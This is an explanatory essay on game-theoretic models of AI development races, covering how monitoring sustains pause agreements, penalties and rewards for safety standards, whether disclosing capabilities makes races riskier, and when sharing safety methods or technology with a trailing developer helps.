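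Time can weaken an agreement even if both sides keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country, the follower, starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means adopting methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would therefore need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still.

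These 12 months are the response window, the time the leader has to discover the breach and react before losing its lead. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months. The follower gets no closer to the leader in capability, but a secret program that starts later begins with more computing power.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0. Successful cheating gains a country 0.7 over cooperation, and being discovered reduces its payoff by 2.2 compared with success. A discovery probability of $0.7/2.2$, or about 32 percent, is enough to deter cheating. This is the earlier condition with a gain of 0.7,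 a penalty of 2.2 and no false alarms.

As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 percent, so they have to search harder and monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
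| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. A fixed deadline for detecting breaches can fail even sooner. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breach that begins at month 12, they meet a one-year deadline but are too late, because the follower catches up after 8.61 months. A long agreement would need either a deadline that tightens over time or an earlier restart.

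The agreement lasts longer if cooperation is worth more. Gan considers a rule that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and assumes that inspectors can verify compliance. The rule lowers the assumed risk of disaster under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the agreement more valuable and a breakout less tempting. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

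Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8. The model stops there because the planned restart then comes before a country that cheats could catch up, not because cooperation breaks down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

Similar rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, can catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement fails from the start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it can begin at half that cost because the critical window is then 3.45 months, shorter than the catch-up time.

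Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the figures in months are not forecasts. The more general result is that a visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond runs out. That result also depends on computing power continuing to grow. An agreement that limited new data centers as well as research would make the time run out more slowly, but Gan takes the growth of computing power as given.

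The response window also assumes that losing the lead temporarily is serious. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader. But when the pause ends, the leader restarts with far greater research capacity and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If only the final result mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the deadline in the table would be too strict.

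At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2 by Gan's formula, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government worried that its rival is irrational or might misjudge its chances would not be satisfied with that minimum level.

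Finally, the leader must be willing to carry out its threat to race if it discovers a breach. Gan's game assumes a 40 percent chance of disaster in an open race, but the simulation behind it gives 80 percent. A danger that high can make an agreement more valuable, but it also makes the threat less credible, because the follower knows the leader would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

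### What outsiders can check

Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect because it depends on large buildings, specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Gan's example is Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Gan leaves open how well these inspections would work in practice.

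Counting chips reveals little about how they are used. The same chips can serve customers, train more capable models or run safety experiments, as they do in Gan's model. Inspectors could therefore confirm a limit on the total number of chips more easily than a rule about how a company divides its work. A secret program might also be small enough that inspectors looking for a huge data center could miss it. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is only as productive as research using 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, and diffusion accounts for most of the rest of its progress.

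Documents can show whether a company followed a procedure. To verify the six weeks of tests, an inspector could compare the planned dates with computer logs and the record of who approved the release. Honest companies would seldom fail such a check, so $f$ would be low. $q$ depends on whether the company can hide or rewrite records. Outsiders have this problem with Anthropic's six-week delay, which only the company's own documents confirm.

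Test results provide more direct evidence about the system. An inspector can repeat a test and compare the result with the company's report, but this reveals only the faults that the test can find. A company could comply fully with the standard and still release a dangerous system, in which case the standard would remove the gain from cheating but little of the danger.

Safety effort is the hardest to measure. A company can count engineers as safety staff while they mostly improve the product, and some research serves both safety and the product. This weakens Gan's most attractive proposal, because the extra months from matched safety research depend on verifying that the follower does the research. By Gan's calculation, the proposal still extends the agreement if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

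Inspectors' findings also have to lead to a decision. Gan cites a US government assessment of START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating was significant, and having countermeasures ready in time. A standard for AI needs all three, and disputes over an ambiguous finding would take up some of the time available to respond. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between discovery and response ends cooperation at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and a two-month delay ends it at month 10.9.

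### Inspection and secrecy

Inspecting AI developers may itself create a security risk. According to Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. Similarly, an inspector who confirms that a data center is following the rules may also learn how its owner trains models, or how someone could steal them. A leak would hurt the leader most and give the most help to a trailing developer.

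Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so this objection lies outside the model. To see how much it could matter, suppose inspections also caused each country a security loss of 0.3, a fifth of its gain from the agreement. Each country would then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, the critical window would rise to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

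If inspections leaked the leader's methods, the leader could also have less time to respond to a breach. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which those methods spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, which gives the leader more time to react.

Inspectors need not reveal everything they see. An independent body could examine a company's records and tell its rivals only whether it had complied. The embedded evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh mention could similarly report how far a developer has got without revealing its methods, which rivals don't need to know. Inspectors could also focus on facts that reveal little about methods, such as the number of chips or the dates of a test.

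Rivals must then trust the inspectors. A laggard that suspects the leader has misled or influenced the inspectors will get little assurance from a certificate of compliance. Secrecy may weaken deterrence less than it weakens assurance, because the inspectors might still catch cheats. Companies in the same country can rely on courts and regulators that already handle confidential information. Two hostile states have no such authority above them, and a leak between them would threaten their security as well as their profits. So Coe and Vaynman's objection is much stronger for an agreement between the United States and China than for one among American companies.

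### Penalties and rewards

Existing rules provide for some inspection, but their penalties are small compared with the prize in a decisive race. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can raise $q$, but $(q-f)F$ stays small if $F$ is only some embarrassment. The Accord might still provide assurance if the companies learned and believed one another's audit results.

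The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. The company's gain from skipping the tests, 0.08, is about 13 percent of the value of winning, 0.6. Even if inspectors caught every breach and made no mistakes, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would deter the company only if winning was worth less than about three months' revenue. With assurance, which reduced the gain to 0.02, the fine would deter the company if winning was worth less than about 11 months' revenue. A fine of this size might stop a company from rushing an ordinary product, but not from skipping tests to win a lasting lead.

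Blocking a release would be a much heavier penalty. The blocking power Amodei proposes would also shorten the lag, because the company would be checked before it could profit from a breach.

Rewards can also deter cheating. Suppose a developer that passes inspection receives a reward $V$, such as a government contract or access to computing power. A careful developer passes with probability $1-f$ and a cheating one with probability $1-q$, so being careful raises the expected reward by $(q-f)V$. A reward of 0.4 thus deters cheating as well as a penalty of 0.4. But a reward also gives a trailing developer a reason to accept the standard, whereas the risk of an undeserved penalty discourages it from joining.

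Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare the two in a simulated population of 100 developers. The developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Unsafe developers advance faster, but a setback may destroy their own gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome without incentives depends on the risk of a setback:

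- Below about 33 percent, unsafe development pays better for the group, and most developers choose it.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, the group would earn more if everyone were safe, but most developers are unsafe.
- Above about 78 percent, most developers are safe anyway.

Incentives are needed only in the middle range. Han and colleagues add safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slows them down. Other safe developers can speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Sanctions reduce unsafe development under a wider range of conditions than rewards do, and can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by considerably more.

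Few developers in the simulation give rewards for long. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any does better than one that gives it. The generous strategy therefore tends to die out, although it first helps safe development spread. When both rewards and sanctions are available, sanctions usually prevail. An outside body, such as a government, may have to pay for rewards if they are to last.

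Han and colleagues warn of over-regulation in the lowest range of risk, where very effective sanctions reduce unsafe development even though the group would earn more from its extra speed. Rewards do not cause this problem in the simulation. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions the stronger choice when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

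The warning applies less well to a shared disaster. In this model, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk, and the group's earnings leave out customers and the public. If a failure could harm everyone, fast and unsafe development would be best for society only if the risk were much lower, and a rule that looked excessive to the developers might be justified. The simulated developers also always recognize an unsafe move by the next round and never punish a safe one by mistake. With a realistic rate of false alarms, sanctions would sometimes slow careful companies, and the delay would hurt a trailing developer most.

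## What happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities

Inspectors checking whether a developer meets a safety standard may also learn how advanced its systems are. If rivals find out, they may change their precautions even though nobody has broken a rule. A company that learns it is two years behind may stop taking risks, while one that learns it has almost caught up has more reason to skip its tests. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the race becomes more dangerous as teams know more about capabilities, including their own.

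### Three states of knowledge

In that model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. With two teams and an enmity of $e$, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- $\mu/(2e)$ if nobody knows any capability (no information)
- $x/(1+e)$ if each team knows only its own capability, where $x$ is the winner's (private information)
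- $\Delta/e$ if everyone knows both capabilities, where $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage (public information).

With no information, both teams choose the same safety $s$ and each has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$, so the team gains $es\varepsilon/\mu$. It also loses $\varepsilon/2$, because the half of races it would have won anyway become riskier. The gain and loss are equal when $s=\mu/(2e)$. With private information, a highly capable team expects to win and can be careful, while a less capable team takes risks.

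The table gives the average risk of disaster from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these examples, the race is always more dangerous when teams learn their own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well can raise or lower the risk, and it lowers it in the first row. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for low enmity and low $\mu$, so their general conclusion that information increases danger is too strong.

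Private information becomes safer than public information as $\mu$ rises, because teams take large risks in different situations. With private information, a winner takes large risks only if its capability is low, which means both teams' capabilities are low. With public information, the leader takes large risks whenever the other team is close, however capable both are. If $\mu=2$, both capabilities are below 0.5 about 6 percent of the time, but the gap between them is below 0.5 about 44 percent of the time. If $\mu=4$, these chances are about 2 and 23 percent.

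A policy could hardly bring about the safest case, in which developers don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case described AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. AI companies can now measure their systems, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

### A wide gap and a narrow gap

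Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and both companies have an enmity of 0.6. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of $0.8/1.6=0.5$, whatever the laggard's capability is. If they learn each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them.

| Laggard's capability | Gap | Risk before disclosure | Risk after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
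| 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 50% | 83% |

Disclosure can show the leader that its rival was too far behind to justify the risks it had been taking, or so close that it would have to take more risk to be sure of winning. Disclosure lowers the risk if the laggard has less than $1/(1+e)$ of the leader's capability, where $e$ is the enmity between them. This threshold is 62.5 percent here and falls to 50 percent at an enmity of 1, so more hostile rivals need a wider gap before disclosure helps.

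### When luck can decide the race

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the capabilities and payoffs of the earlier model but add luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. They describe two states racing for a military technology, and their article went through peer review at the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, $k=x-s$, and state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

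$$\Pr(i \text{ wins})=\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}.$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if $m=1$, 65 percent if $m=6$ and 88 percent if $m=20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same curve for a race to superintelligence, with an uncertainty parameter $\sigma$ in place of $1/m$.

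Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search widely for something that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By this reasoning, a race to train larger versions of today's models would be more decisive than a search for an entirely new method. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long its bombs would take to build, and was spending much more on them.

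Emery-Xu and colleagues find the equilibrium for the same three cases. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of a state's capability plus the luck of the contest. With no information, both states choose

$$s=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\mu}{2e\,[F(\mu)-F(0)]}\right\}.$$

The term in brackets is 1 without luck and smaller with it, so luck makes both states more careful. With private information, a state of capability $x$ chooses

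$$s(x)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x}F(c)^e\,dc}{F(x)^e}\right\},$$

which again rises with the state's own capability and becomes $x/(1+e)$ without luck.

With public information there is exactly one equilibrium. It usually has no simple formula, but it does when the two states are exactly tied. A small increase $\varepsilon$ in one state's safety raises its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$, because it wins half the time. The increase also lowers its chance of winning by $m\varepsilon/4$, which reduces its expected payoff by $es$ times that amount. Both states therefore choose $s=2/(me)$, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.6, tied rivals are completely safe if $m$ is below about 3.3, but have a safety of only 0.33 if $m=10$. In the earlier model they would have had no safety at all.

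### When disclosure makes the race safer

Disclosure has the same two opposing effects as in the example. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the average risk for an enmity of 0.9 and $\mu=1.44$, and find that public information is safer when $m$ is below 6 and private information when it is above 6. The percentages in the table are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

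| Decisiveness $m$ | Risk with no information | Risk with public information | Is private or public information safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 18% | Public |
| 6 | 5% | 44% | About equal |
| 10 | 11% | 52% | Private |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | About equal |

When capabilities are public, the risk depends strongly on decisiveness because the two states' performances are nearly equal. A little luck can reverse the result, so cutting safety no longer reliably wins the race and both states stop cutting it. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1, the risk falls from 83 percent with no luck to 65 percent at $m=10$, 32 percent at $m=5$ and zero at $m=2$. When capabilities are private, performances are usually further apart, so a little luck seldom changes the winner. A state with low capability also can't tell whether its rival is far ahead, and it keeps taking risks.

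The last row shows that disclosure can do more harm in a race with some luck than in the most decisive race, which has none. Without luck, a laggard that is far behind cannot win, so the leader can be completely careful. With some luck, the laggard may still win, and it is usually the less careful of the two. In the example with a gap of 0.6, the risk is zero without luck but about 17 percent at $m=10$.

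The values in the paper's plot also happen to be almost exactly those at which private and public information are equally safe in *Racing to the Precipice*. At an enmity of 0.5, the two are equally safe when $\mu$ is about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition that would put this point at about 2.42, but it has a cube where the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a square. Even with the square, the condition is correct only for an enmity of up to about 0.62, so it doesn't apply to the values in their plot.

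The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both find that private information can be safer or more dangerous than public information. Armstrong and colleagues consider only races without luck, where a rival just behind is the greatest threat, while Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this threat shrinks quickly once luck matters. For two AI companies, the disagreement depends on whether a slightly better system wins nearly everything. If customers stay with their suppliers and the second-best company can sell its product, $m$ is low and disclosure looks fairly safe. Disclosure looks more dangerous if the next system will give its owner a lasting advantage.

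Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes in all three cases, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. A laggard can then endanger everyone by being careless with a system it never successfully deploys, and keeping capabilities secret does not solve this.

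### What past races can show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | American and Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

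In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Believing it was behind, the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that accurate information might have prevented a dangerous race. However, correcting the false belief did not end the race, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after 1961.

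The space race fits the model better. The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then revived a delayed American program. An American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik, following a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers accept inspections in return for civilian technology.

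These cases are weak evidence for the model's main prediction. The researchers chose them to illustrate it, and the cases mostly show how fast countries built things, while the model is about how many precautions countries gave up. Countries also had other reasons for what they did. For example, states without nuclear weapons might have stayed out of a race because they feared sanctions rather than because they knew how far behind they were.

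The paper recommends disclosing capabilities early, when progress is uncertain, and keeping them private in the final stage of a race. This advice would be hard to follow because nobody can measure $m$ directly, rivals may disagree about it, and developers can't take back what they have disclosed. A company that knew its rival's exact position a year ago can make a good guess about the rival's position today, so early disclosure may make later secrecy impossible.

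### Proving compliance without revealing capability

In both models, developers choose their safety level once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, but their calculations leave this effect out. A binding standard also limits the harm that disclosure can do. Suppose a verifiable standard requires a safety level of at least 0.5 in the earlier example. A leader that learns of a gap of 0.1 then can't cut its safety level to 0.17, so the risk is at most 50 percent instead of 83 percent. Developers would therefore be sensible to make their precautions verifiable before they reveal how advanced they are.

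An inspector who tells rivals only whether a company ran its six weeks of tests can in principle avoid revealing how capable its model is, since a company can run the tests on a strong model or a weak one. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they could not show that a company had recorded all its models.

Rivals can learn something even if the inspector reports only that a company has passed. If the inspector issues a certificate for each model, rivals learn when a new model is nearly ready. A certificate issued every three months, covering everything the company did in that time, would reveal less. Many rules also become stricter as systems become more capable, as OpenAI's do at its High and Critical levels. A certificate that a company has met the requirements for the Critical level reveals that it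 has a system at that level. To avoid this, the inspector would have to give every company the same certificate, stating only that the company had met the requirements that applied to it. Rivals would then have to trust the inspector to have applied the right requirements, and a long delay before a release might still reveal which ones they were.

Developers find it harder to share evidence of safety without revealing capabilities when the evidence is a test result. A test of whether a system can break into computer networks measures a danger, but it also measures skill at programming and planning, so rivals learn a good deal about the system from a published score. They learn less from tests of safeguards, such as tests of whether outsiders can steal the model or get around its restrictions, because a weak system can have strong safeguards.

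Reporting only whether a system passed a capability threshold can still increase the risk. Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 1, luck plays no part in the race, and an evaluator announces that both companies in the earlier example are above 0.5. Each now knows that its rival cannot be far behind. With this narrower range, the private-information model gives a safety of $(x-0.5)/(1+e)$. The leader's safety falls from 0.5 to $0.3/1.6$, or about 0.19, so the risk rises from 50 to 81 percent. If the laggard's capability is 0.7, the announcement raises the risk nearly as much as revealing both capabilities exactly would.

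An evaluator could not reliably avoid this by telling rivals their positions only when they are far apart. Companies that knew of this policy would take silence to mean that the race was close, and might cut back on safety. The evaluator would have to withhold capability information in every case, and so lose the benefit of reassuring a leader that is far ahead.

When the rule is a limit on capability, a firm cannot prove that it is complying without revealing how advanced it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that pace development by keeping their systems exactly at the safety threshold. Even if an inspector reported only that a firm was at or below the limit, rivals would know it was at the limit if it had no reason to hold back further. In that model the information is useful because each firm can see that the other is holding back and can respond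 if it stops. Developers that want to pace the frontier together must accept that rivals will know roughly how advanced they are, though they could keep much more private if they agreed only on testing procedures.

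## Sharing safety methods and technology with the trailing developer

A developer can keep its capabilities private and still give a rival its safety methods, such as a better way to stop AI agents from leaving their test environment. But a method that makes a shortcut less dangerous also makes it more attractive. This complicates the case for helping the trailing developer, which might seem to need the help most because, in several of the models, it has the strongest reason to take risks.

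### When a safer technology increases the danger

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. Suppose the leader in the earlier example finds a method that halves the risk of disaster when a company skips its tests, from 12 to 6 percent, and shares it with the laggard. Skipping the tests still raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent, and running them still carries a 2 percent risk of disaster.

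At an enmity of 0.2, the trailing developer runs its tests without the new method, because skipping them would bring a gain of $0.2\times0.20=0.04$ and a loss of $0.8\times0.10=0.08$. The new method reduces the loss to $0.8\times0.04=0.032$, which is less than the gain, so the developer skips the tests and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 6 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, the developer was already skipping its tests, so the method lowers the risk from 12 to 6 percent.

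| Laggard's enmity | Before sharing | After sharing | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Runs the tests | Runs the tests | Stays at 2% |
| Between 1/6 and 1/3 | Runs the tests | Skips the tests | Rises from 2% to 6% |
| Above 1/3 | Skips the tests | Skips the tests | Falls from 12% to 6% |

Sharing a safety method therefore helps if the trailing developer is already skipping the tests. It increases the danger if the method lowers the risk enough to make a careful trailing developer skip them, but not enough to make skipping them as safe as testing was before. A method that reduced the risk of skipping the tests to 2 percent could not increase the danger from any trailing developer.

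The leader's interest follows the same pattern. If both companies have an enmity of 0.6, sharing raises the leader's expected payoff by 0.06, because it halves the number of disasters without making the laggard more likely to win. If both have an enmity of 0.2, sharing lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.08, because disasters become more common and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to 30 percent. In this example, hostile rivals gain the most from helping each other, though they may be the least willing to do it.

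Other safety methods reduce the safety tax. If the leader shared a way to run the same tests in three weeks instead of six, the trailing developer would have less reason to skip them. In this calculation, sharing such a method cannot backfire. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that, for weapons, researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead of a more dangerous one.

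### Proposition 1

The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* produces the same effect. Its Proposition 1 applies to a tie in which the partial implementation risk is low enough and low-tech performance is intermediate. Under these conditions, the total risk over the race rises with the full implementation risk, the danger of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge, until the full implementation risk reaches a threshold. At that threshold, the total risk drops to a lower level and stays there, because both players switch to the weaker version that they understand better.

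Stafford and colleagues prove this only for the tie, but their numerical calculations indicate that it also holds when one player is behind. They illustrate the gap with a partial implementation risk of 5 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, the outcome depends on the full implementation risk:

- Below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is one in which everyone deploys at full strength, whether leading, trailing or level.
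- Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits and the leader makes cautious attempts, though both deploy at full strength if the laggard catches up.
- Above about 20 percent, there is a much safer equilibrium. Nobody deploys while one player is behind, and both make only cautious attempts if they draw level.

The paper shows the total risk as a graph. Solving the model with the paper's values gives these percentages.

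| Full implementation risk | Total risk at an enmity of 0.3 | Total risk at an enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 8% | 9% | 9% |

A method that reduces the full implementation risk from 25 to 16 percent makes the race between the milder rivals about four times as dangerous, but it reduces the total risk between the more hostile rivals by about a third. Safer methods can also increase the danger between hostile rivals. An improvement from 35 to 25 percent more than triples their total risk, because they start to deploy at full strength when the full implementation risk is still above 30 percent.

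For the milder rivals, the risk of disaster never returns to 4 percent, even if further research lowers the risk of full implementation to 5 percent, the same as partial implementation. Once everyone deploys at full strength, the race ends in disaster slightly more often than a single attempt does. To get back to 4 percent, researchers would have to make partial implementation safer too.

Autonomous weapons are the paper's main example. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use while substantial risks remained. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk a great deal. But if a rival is already deploying its most dangerous systems, waiting deprives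 the rival of help that would have made everyone safer.

### How likely sharing is to backfire

A related model by Trager, Bova and three co-authors is more optimistic. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version, explains how the model works. Each developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so the developer can have more safety, more performance or some of both. Risk compensation usually cancels part of the safety benefit, as it may with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition can cancel all of it, leaving deployed systems as risky as before.

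Total risk can rise only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive. Reckless developers already operate at this boundary, so they cannot trade extra safety for performance, and a breakthrough always lowers their risk.

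The difference from *Safety Not Guaranteed* is probably due largely to the choices players have. A small improvement in safety can cause a large jump in risk when players can only wait, deploy a weak version or deploy a strong one, but it leads to only a small adjustment when they can change their precautions gradually. A government deciding whether to field autonomous weapons is closer to the first case. A company deciding how many weeks to test a model that it will release anyway is closer to the second, so sharing safety methods among AI companies is less likely to backfire than the table suggests.

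Both models support the rule that sharing is safest when the rival is already taking the risk that the method reduces, when the method reduces what a developer gives up by being cautious, or when the improvement is very large. The rule is hard to apply because the leader has to guess what its rival would do without the method. If the rival has already released a dangerous kind of system, that release is better evidence than any estimate of the rival's enmity.

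### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader could also share some of its technology on condition that the laggard stops racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, work out when two states would both keep such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. Like *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the paper is a preliminary draft.

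Both states in the model build up knowledge of AI, and one starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and may or may not lead to a discovery.
2. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states.
3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
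4. The state with more knowledge can give some of it to the other.

Ordinary discoveries are useful too. A state gets the whole benefit of a discovery when no other state knows about it, and half the benefit when a second state does. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half the benefit from then on.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, they go back to racing for good.

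The laggard gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first, and in return gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to win, and no longer suffers from the failures that the laggard's research would have caused. There are fewer failures overall because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard uses only designs the leader has already tested.

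### A gap neither too small nor too large

As the gap between the developers widens, the trailing developer becomes more willing to accept the bargain, because it gives up a smaller chance of winning, but the leader becomes less willing, because it would probably win a race anyway. A bargain is possible only when the gap is a size at which both are willing.

In one of the paper's examples, both developers cooperate only when the gap between them is exactly two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader prefers to stop sharing when it is three or more. With other parameter values, the range of gaps that allows cooperation can be wider.

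Surprisingly for a model of racing, higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach, because a leader that fears defeat will share to avoid even a small chance of it. In the example, the loser suffers a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never share, because defeat would not be bad enough to justify doing so.

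Stafford and Trager find that this pattern depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will either accept a bargain or give up without one. If they are worth more, even a distant laggard wants to keep doing research, and the leader may agree to share only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. If they are worth more still, no bargain works, however large or small the gap. But if failures in the laggard's research would harm the leader enough, the leader will share technology just to stop that research, however far behind the laggard is.

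By this reasoning, a company four months behind might be able to bargain with the leader, but one two years behind would have little to offer except a promise not to cause accidents.

### Why not pay in money?

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails without a court to enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so eventually the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the two never reach an agreement.

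Sharing technology keeps the gap between the leader and the trailing developer constant. The trailing developer can therefore always threaten to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. Sharing technology has the greatest advantage over paying money when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

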